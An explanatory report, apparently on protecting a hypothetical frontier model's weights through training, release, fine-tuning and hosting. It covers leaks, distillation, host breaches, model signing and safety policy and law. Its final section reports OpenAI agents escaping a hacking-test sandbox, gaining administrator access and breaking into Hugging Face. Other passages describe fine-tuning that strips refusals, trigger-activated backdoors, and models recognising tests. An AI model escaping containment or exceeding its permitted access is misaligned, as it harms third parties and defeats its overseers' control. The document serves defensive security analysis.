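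A third mistake reportedly occurred at OpenAI, whose coding tool Codex briefly displayed an internal menu. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the menu listed GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models, and that some developers tried GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared. The evidence for this incident is much weaker than for the other two.

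| Incident | What outsiders got | What the developer could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos database | Facts about an unreleased model | Close the database; strengthen access controls before the launch |
| Claude Code | A product's source code | Withdraw the update; change defences that relied on secrecy |
| Codex menu (reported) | Brief use of unreleased models | Remove the menu; check what people asked |
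| Mythos Preview | Answers from a restricted model | End the access; replace credentials; search the logs |
| LLaMA | Complete weights | Request removal of copies |
| Mistral model | Compressed weights | Request removal; try to trace the copy to a customer |

A release checklist could have caught the first three problems. Before each launch, Heron's developer could automatically compare the new software package with the previous one and block any unexpected file. Someone could also log in with an ordinary customer account and list every model and document they can see. These checks take minutes. People under pressure tend to tick boxes without looking, so the release system should block publication until the automatic checks have passed.

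### Copying a model through its answers

Once customers can send questions to Heron, a rival can try distillation, training its own model on Heron's answers. The rival still needs a base model, chips and engineers, but it can skip some of the research behind Heron.

Controls that protect the weights file have little effect on distillation. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of Heron's 2-terabyte checkpoint, and they leave the network as ordinary customer traffic. Developers routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is over permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

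A staged release postpones the problem. Fifty known organisations have a lot to lose by breaking their contracts, and the developer can notice if one of them sends a million questions. The Discord group could also have saved Mythos's answers, but it would not have collected much because it was only a few people building websites.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps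 US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more credit. Separating the effect of distillation from that of a company's own research would require training records that the companies keep private.

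Developers can limit how much each account may ask, and look for and close groups of accounts that behave alike. Martindale notes that direct attempts may be fairly simple to stop, but that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Heron's developer cannot stop these purchases by closing accounts, because the buyer may never have had one. It could forbid customers and resellers from selling their records, but it would have trouble finding out who did.

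### Controls for the first users

Suppose Heron's developer admits 50 organisations. Giving each one a single login and letting its managers decide who uses it would be convenient, but the developer couldn't tell whether the person using a bank's login was one of its engineers or an engineer's friend.

A safer arrangement gives every user a personal account tied to a physical security key and a registered device. On each request, the service should check that the person is allowed to use Heron, not just the company's other models. A borrowed password would then fail on another member's computer. A contractor could still invite friends to use the model at the contractor's own desk, but the logs would show whose account they had used. Automated programs can't touch a security key, so the developer has to restrict them in another way, for example by accepting their requests only from the partner's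 own network.

The developer also needs to monitor use from the first hour. With only 50 organisations, staff can call a partner whenever they see an unfamiliar device or location. Reading requests is less reliable here than with most products, because Glasswing partners look for vulnerabilities all day and a criminal would do the same. A criminal might therefore blend in better than a group that built websites, and identity checks may catch more intruders than reading requests does.

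If something goes wrong, the developer should be able to cut off one person, one organisation or everyone within minutes. A developer may also need to cut off access for other reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no way to apply the order to individuals, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*.

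The shutdown was fast, but it also affected customers the order did not cover. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a narrower shutdown possible, but they require the developer to collect and protect identity documents, the kind of personal data that the Mercor breach exposed. That tradeoff is reasonable for a few thousand users of a restricted model, though it is much harder to justify for millions of people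 who use a model for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, by September only US organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.1, with separate checks for cyber defenders and life-science researchers. If that is right, the programme had narrowed geographically since June, when it covered more than 15 countries.

### The case for open release

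Meta has long argued that closed models are less safe than they look. In Value The Markets' summary of the argument, closed models leak anyway and give people a false sense of security, whereas with an open model everyone at least knows what is available. The LLaMA and Mythos cases lend this some support, since the restriction failed within about a week in both. Publishing the weights also removes the need to vet early partners.

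The argument's weakness is its assumption that all leaks are equally serious. In the Mythos case, a handful of people used the model for at least two weeks, and Anthropic could then shut them out. Publishing the weights would have given everyone the model permanently, before Mozilla had patched its 271 vulnerabilities. Even an imperfect restriction can give developers time to fix flaws. Outsiders can also learn from independent tests what a closed model can do.

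Meta's argument is much stronger once an equally capable open model exists, because an attacker can download that one instead, so secrecy matters more for a new model than for an old one. Even a company that plans to publish a model has to protect it from tampering until its release, and may want to keep its training methods secret.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. In August 2026, a group of U.S. senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that sudden cut-offs could make American models seem unreliable to customers and allies, while Chinese models are cheap and widely available. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese lab under U.S. trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of lasting harm. Their better example is that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate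 the July break-in because American models refused to help.

That example supports giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals, a less drastic step than publishing the weights. Value The Markets describes OpenAI as favouring wide access for such defenders, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to a small group. A larger programme helps more victims but, as with Glasswing's expansion, increases the number of people who could let in someone unauthorised. Defenders also have to enrol before they need access, since a company can't wait several days during a break-in for a lab to check its identity.

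## Handing models to fine-tuning and hosting services

Many customers fine-tune a model to suit their own work, such as handling a bank's products or a hospital's forms, usually on someone else's machines. A bank might send examples to Heron's developer, which trains a private version of Heron and runs it for the bank. The bank could instead pay a hosting company to train and run an open model, or obtain a finished model file and run it itself.

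| Handoff | Who holds the weights | Who holds the training data | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a closed model through the lab | The lab or its cloud partner | The customer, with a copy at the lab | The customer has a key to the lab's service |
| Tuning an open model at a host | Anyone can have the original; the host has the tuned version and its checkpoints | The customer, with a copy at the host | The customer has a key to the host, and the host may have keys to the customer's systems |
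| Receiving a finished model file | The new operator and anyone who kept a copy | Usually only whoever trained the model | The new operator issues its own |

A thief who steals the bank's key to the lab's service can use the tuned Heron until someone cancels the key, but cannot copy the model. A break-in at a host can expose the tuned weights, the data and the keys together.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide states that new users can no longer join. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o on its own cloud and invited customers to move their training data there. Customers who accepted would have had their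 data at both companies until they deleted the copy at OpenAI.

### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, the start-up where intruders reached incomplete model weights, trains and runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had reached settings that some customers used in automated tests of their models, which contained API keys and other secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or requests.

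On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks confirmed that the early October breach had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained the credentials.

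The second breach came on 24 October, a day after a security incident at the outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruder ran an unauthorised program on those machines. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks detected and contained the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks' customers had been relying on the cloud provider's security, which many of them had probably never assessed.

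Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that makes money by "LLMjacking", or stealing access to AI models and reselling it. The victim pays for the buyers' use. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that responders at Google's security firm Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. A group with this business would want working keys more than half-trained models, so it may have taken the weights only because it had access to them.

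The credentials also gave access to systems outside Fireworks. On 7 October someone used valid credentials to read a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off. The exposed material included driver's licence records of more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from users' coding sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker copied the records, found credentials in a small number of them and used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000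 users may have received one. Cursor found no effect on its production systems or its own app.

David cautions that no company has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all these incidents. Cursor's account nevertheless shows how one key can expose others, because the read-only key in that case gave access to data that contained more keys.

### Why half-trained customer models matter

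"Incomplete models" could mean that training had not finished or that the intruder got only some of the files. 杨 describes the weights as unfinished. No public account identifies the models or how far their training had gone.

A half-tuned model is much more useful to a thief than an early pretraining checkpoint. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it has most of that model's abilities after the first step. The thief also gains whatever the customer has added. If a law firm tunes an open model on 20,000 confidential contracts, the model has trained on 10,000 of them by the halfway point and may be able to reproduce passages. It may also have lost some of its refusals before anyone has tested it.

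The value of a stolen tuned model depends on what the thief can get elsewhere. A common form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, which are useless without the originals. The thief can download the original model if it is open, but would also have to steal it if it is a closed model such as Heron.

The Fireworks breach harmed customers who had paid for tuning. It was not a theft of a frontier lab's weights, because Fireworks mainly works with open models, whose original weights are already public. No frontier lab has reported losing a model there. Some customers do substantial training at such hosts, so a future breach could expose a more valuable model. Cursor trained and ran models on Fireworks, but its list of exposed material includes no weights.

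The breaches fit the hypothesis that a change of custody adds risk, since the data and models were lost at a recipient and its supplier. They are weaker evidence about risk during the transfer itself, because the intruder took material that the host was storing or using in routine work.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning

A handoff can weaken a model's safeguards even if no one breaks in. An early study summarised by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to compromise the model's refusals. The institute concluded that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The study weakened the refusals deliberately, but much of the research since then has examined customers who mean no harm.

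The largest of these studies, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), covers 357 models. The researchers tuned six small open models on 1,000 harmless examples translated into nine languages, then sent each model 440 harmful requests on 44 topics and counted how often it complied. After tuning, one of Google's Gemma models often complied about twice as frequently, and a larger Gemma model tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language.

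Other models complied with harmful requests less often after tuning. The smallest, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, did so in every language but Chinese. It also answered fewer ordinary requests, so it may have become less capable rather than safer. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability, so a customer cannot take a good score on an ability test as a sign that the model still refuses harmful requests as it did before tuning.

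Testing only in English can also miss the problem. In two-thirds of cases, Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance rose more when they tested a model in the language it was tuned in than in the English-only comparison. A supplier that checked a Portuguese bank's model only in English might see no change, even though the bank's customers were using a less safe model.

Results for medical models were mixed too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared models tuned for medicine with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit. Safety improved consistently in UltraMedical, declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, and depended on the model's size in MedGemma. UltraMedical's improvement suggests that a careful developer can tune a model for a specialist field without making it less safe.

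The safety of a tuned model is also hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly unimportant changes to the tuning setup. Evaluators increasingly use another AI model to grade the answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how far such grades can be trusted for tuned models in different languages, and checks one grader against human readers and three other automated judges. A single score from a single grader is therefore weak evidence that a tuned model is safe.

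None of these figures is an estimate for Heron. The models in the 357-model study had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers chose fairly strong training settings, although they still saw changes with milder ones. A lab's own service also has filters outside the model that fine-tuning does not change. The studies do show that the effect is hard to predict from the data or the original model, so someone has to test each tuned version.

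### What providers screen for

Providers can check a customer's data before training, the tuned model before deployment, and requests and answers once the model is in use. Microsoft describes the first two checks. Its system checks uploaded data for categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and hate, and fails the job if it finds content above a set severity. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and does not pay for the job. After training, the system checks the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

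OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide states that the company checks all fine-tuned models. OpenAI may also restrict or block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky, which catches some misuse that appears only after deployment.

Each check can miss things. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset can look completely innocent and still produce a model that appears harmless in tests but has a dangerous ability that only a trigger reveals. Stricter filters would catch more but would also reject legitimate work, because a hospital's training data may describe self-harm and a security firm's may describe attacks.

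Screening is also much more effective at a lab than at a service that hosts open models. If Heron's developer rejects a dataset, the customer cannot tune Heron anywhere else, whereas a customer rejected by an open-model host can download the same model and tune it on rented chips.

### Altered and malicious model files

Loading a model file could give an attacker control of the recipient's machine, because some older file formats can contain code that runs when the model loads. Security researchers have found such files in public model libraries. Newer formats that store only numbers and descriptions remove most of this danger, and operators can also open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine first.

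A safer file format does not protect against changes to the model's weights. A model would still load normally if someone had given it a backdoor or removed its refusals. Not all such changes are secret. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face and selected some for closer study, including models whose makers had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals. Only some of the descriptions had safety notes. An operator who chooses a file by its name and test scores may therefore get a model with quite different safeguards from the original.

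The library that distributes the files is also a target, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed, so recipients should be able to check a file without relying on information from the library.

### How model signing works

Model signing provides that check. Suppose Heron's developer sends the weights to a new host.

1. The developer lists every file in the package, including the weights, the settings and the file that divides text into tokens, and calculates a fingerprint for each.
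2. It signs the list with a private key, a secret code that only the developer should have. The signature covers the whole list, so nobody can replace an entry without invalidating it.
3. The host obtains the matching public key from a source it already trusts, not from the place where it downloaded the model. It uses this key to check that the signature is the developer's.
4. The host recalculates the fingerprints from the files it received and compares them with the signed list. It also looks for missing or extra files.
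5. The host's software refuses to load the model if any check fails, and repeats the checks whenever a machine loads the files from storage.

These checks are quick. A machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second could read Heron's 2 terabytes in about 17 minutes, and several machines could share the work.

The attack on Cursor's marketplace involved ordinary software, but it shows what signatures are for. Cursor reports that the malicious copies of the extensions were never in the original source, only in the temporary store from which it served users. Checking the publisher's signature on each user's computer could have exposed the substitution, unless the attacker also had the publisher's key.

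A valid signature proves only that someone with the developer's private key signed these exact files. It does not prove that the model is safe, that its training data was clean or that nobody tampered with it before signing. If a contractor plants a backdoor during post-training, the developer will sign the backdoored model. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. An attacker can also supply an old version with a genuine signature and a known flaw, so the host has to check the version number too. Signing also does not keep the weights secret.

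Fine-tuning and compression invalidate the original signature, so whoever makes the new version has to sign it and record which signed original it came from. The recipient then has to trust both signers. When fine-tuning produces only a small add-on file, as described earlier, the host can check the unchanged original against the lab's signature and the add-on against the fine-tuner's.

Tools for signing models exist, but most models are probably still unsigned. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia has signed models in its own catalogue. There appears to be no public count of how many model files have signatures or how many recipients check them. The second number matters more, because a signature gives no protection unless the recipient checks it.

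### Defences for each handoff

When customers tune Heron through the developer's own service, the developer should store each customer's data and tuned version separately, under different encryption keys. It should test the tuned version before the customer can use it, and again after any change to the base model or the filters. The test should be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If tuning doubled the share of harmful requests that Heron answers from 5% to 10%, the number answered in a test of 440 harmful requests would rise from about 22 to 44, which is hard to mistake for chance. In a test of 50, it would rise from two or three to five, which could easily be chance.

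The tests should use the language of the customer's users and include harmless requests. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes software for measuring and repairing weakened safeguards, separately counts refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming. Without that count, a model that refused almost everything would look safe.

The developer can repair a model that fails, but the available repairs depend on the handoff. Some methods in *SafeTune* need only the tuned model and two reference versions, and take seconds. Others repeat the tuning with added protection, which requires the original dataset. A customer at a host still has that dataset, while someone who received only the finished file usually does not.

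For companies that host open models, separation between customers matters most. A stolen internal credential should open at most one customer's environment, and a research machine at an outside provider should not contain customer data. After the breaches, Fireworks cancelled credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and moved some training to isolated environments with extra network and storage protection, according to 杨. Complete separation costs more because hosts keep prices down by letting many customers share the same chips. Confidential computing can reduce what the host's staff can read while a job runs, but it does not protect a key the customer has stored elsewhere in the host's systems.

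Customers should also give the host less data, because a promise not to retain data helps only with the services it covers. Fireworks had such a policy for requests and for one of its training tools. It found no evidence that anyone had exposed customers' requests, but intruders still reached secrets and datasets that customers had stored for other jobs. A bank, for example, could remove names and passwords from its training examples before uploading them and delete the dataset when training ends.

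Credentials should expire when the job ends. If a customer runs one six-hour training job a week, a key that works only during the jobs is valid for 312 hours a year instead of 8,760. An intruder who stays inside the host can wait for the next key, so the customer also needs to limit what each key can access and where it can be used. Cursor has since extended network restrictions so that stolen credentials do not work outside their intended location. That would stop a thief on another network but not one working from the host's own machines.

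When the new operator receives a finished file, it has to do most of the work. It should check the signature, open the file in isolation, run its own safety tests and supply the filters that did not come with the weights. If the model is closed, the developer should also require the host to match the developer's security controls, as Anthropic does with its cloud partners.

If another company holds the weights or data, the contract should say how soon that company must report a breach. Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October, someone read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber received notice and cut the connection on 9 October. Even a 24-hour deadline might have been too late, so the host should be able to cancel every key its customers have given it as soon as it suspects a theft. Where only the customer can cancel a key, the host should warn the customer at once, without waiting to learn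 exactly what happened.

Early warnings will often be incomplete. In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the workplace software company Notion records that Fireworks first told it on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks said that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of customers' AI chats. Notion had already disconnected its systems on 3 November. A contract should therefore require updates as well as a first notice, and give the customer access to the relevant logs. The customer should also keep its own list of everything it has sent to the host, so it can start replacing keys and warning people while the host is still investigating.

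## What company policies and laws require at each stage

A contract between Heron's developer and a hosting company binds only those two companies. Broader rules come from developers' own safety policies, laws, and voluntary agreements with governments. Depending on the rule, protection may have to start on the first day of training, the day a test finds a dangerous ability, or the day of release. Few of these rules set a minimum level of security for the weights.

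### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link stronger protection to capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that each company describes in advance. The main trigger is a finding that a model has reached a threshold, or that the company can't rule this out.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be current. A model reaches the first threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. Two higher thresholds concern help with novel weapons and the automation of AI research.

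At these higher thresholds, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 but does not promise to meet that level itself, because it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For novel weapons, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical development work.

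In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard must protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because everyone who downloads them then has an unguarded model.

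Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies. The August 2026 report also has a section on the review before internal deployment.

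OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, a High rating in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity also triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating.

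That omission became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework later that month, so the requirements may have changed since.

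Google DeepMind's policy starts earliest, since the company says it applies security measures "before specific CCL thresholds are reached" (Google DeepMind, 2025), where CCL stands for critical capability level. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reaching a tracked level leads to an assessment and proportionate protection while the risk is significant but not yet critical.

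The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND classes such attackers as OC3, so Google's standard is meant to address some of the same threats as SL3, though Google does not claim to meet all of SL3.

### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

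The Code requires security "along the entire model lifecycle", until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. The required measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights. Each developer sets its own security goal and decides which attackers to defend against, but the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code does not specify a RAND level. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as stolen weights, within five days.

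OpenAI covers these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as its public summary under the Code. The company uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The duty to protect weights covers contractors only indirectly, because the framework must address internal and external parties who might take or alter the weights. The law does not prescribe a level of security. Stelling and colleagues note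 that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A law that requires a company to publish and follow a plan makes it harder for the company to abandon the plan quietly, but does not ensure that the plan is strict enough.

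### Voluntary agreements with the US government

The US federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements under which several leading developers would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its testing body, use new models before release (EY).

An executive order of 2 June extended this approach. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government may get up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order only "encourages" developers to take part. Early access gives officials time to find dangers, but it can also add a month to the period when people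 outside the company can use Heron before its release.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The company should also make sure its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

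The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's independent auditor could still matter for security, because outsiders have had to guess the labs' security levels from public information. Publishing the results would make the audits more useful to customers and governments.

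Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them under voluntary agreements.

### The rules at each transition

| Transition | Company policies | Laws and agreements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the first checkpoints | Google applies some measures before a critical level; OpenAI requires safeguards during development at Critical | EU Code covers the whole lifecycle; California requires a published plan for unreleased weights | No common minimum level of security |
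| Finding a dangerous ability | All three companies strengthen protection | The laws rely largely on the companies' own thresholds | The ability may have existed for weeks or months |
| Internal testing and use | Anthropic publishes analyses of some internal models | California requires a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use | A small test can be dangerous without counting as a major deployment |
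| Outside testing | Mostly left to contracts | US agreements encourage government access | No common security standard for testers |
| Limited and general release | OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at High | EU and California require safety documents by release; the US order encourages early access | Partners' security depends on contracts |
| Handing weights to a host | Anthropic requires cloud partners to match its controls | EU security duty stays with the developer | Few direct duties on the host |
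| An incident | Companies choose what to disclose beyond the legal minimum | EU, California and, from 2027, New York require some reports | Narrow definitions leave out near misses |

### The time before a test finds an ability

A model can become dangerous before anyone tests it. Suppose Heron crosses a threshold for hacking ability on day 70 of training. The first full test starts on day 100, the company reaches a conclusion on day 110, and the stronger controls are ready on day 140. Heron has then had the ability for 70 days without the protection that the company considers necessary. If a thief copied a checkpoint on day 100, the later finding would not protect that copy.

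Anthropic's earlier policies limited this delay by scheduling tests. At first it tested its models every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. If an ability is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the average wait for the next test is half the interval. When the six-month limit applied, the change would therefore have raised the average wait from about six and a half weeks to 13 weeks.

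Anthropic changed its three-month testing schedule because it had forced teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also records that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The missing techniques were a more serious problem than the delay, because a weak test can miss an ability completely even when it is done on time. Version 3.4 of the policy sets a schedule for Risk Reports but no fixed interval for testing a model during training.

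Even good tests are becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. A finding that Heron is below a threshold may therefore be wrong, in which case security based on it would be too weak.

One response is to act on uncertainty, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, without waiting for proof that the model had them. This rule starts protection earlier, but it still depends on a test to raise the doubt. Google's tracked levels start some of the work before a model reaches the critical level, but they help less if a model improves so quickly that it passes both levels between two tests.

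A company can also act on a forecast. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research that can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. The company based this on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expects future models to have, not on anything it had seen in current models. According to a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the filing, that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the document covers a single model, while the filing concerns the company's future research.

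A forecast is the better trigger for security. If Heron's developer expects its next model to cross a threshold, the company can build an isolated storage system before training starts. It may spend money on a danger that never appears, but it can use the system for later models. The forecast helps only if the company acts on it, and in Anthropic's case, meeting the threshold does not commit the company to SL4.

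On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives the company more time to test models and protect them better. But an unreleased model is especially valuable to a thief, so a pause also lengthens the period in which the company most needs strong security.

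The European and Californian laws set thresholds by the number of calculations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Some of their duties can therefore apply before anyone knows what the model can do. This approach weakens as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the threefold yearly reduction estimated for past years continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is just above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

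### Which duties applied in July 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and OpenAI made its role public a day after linking the break-in to its test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

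KQED's conclusion is probably right, but the wording of the law leaves a little more room for argument. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This category excludes tests designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show both deception and an increased risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

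A wider definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more than a shorter deadline. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the incidents, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. But OpenAI staff had discovered on 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. If the law had required companies to report such near misses within 72 hours, officials would have known by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. They might not have acted on the report, but they could at least have asked why OpenAI had resumed its tests.

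SB 53 did require OpenAI to publish how it manages risks from internal use and to follow its own plan. The public record does not show whether it followed that plan. Its duties in the EU are also unclear, because one of the models was unreleased and the harm may not have been serious enough to require a report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

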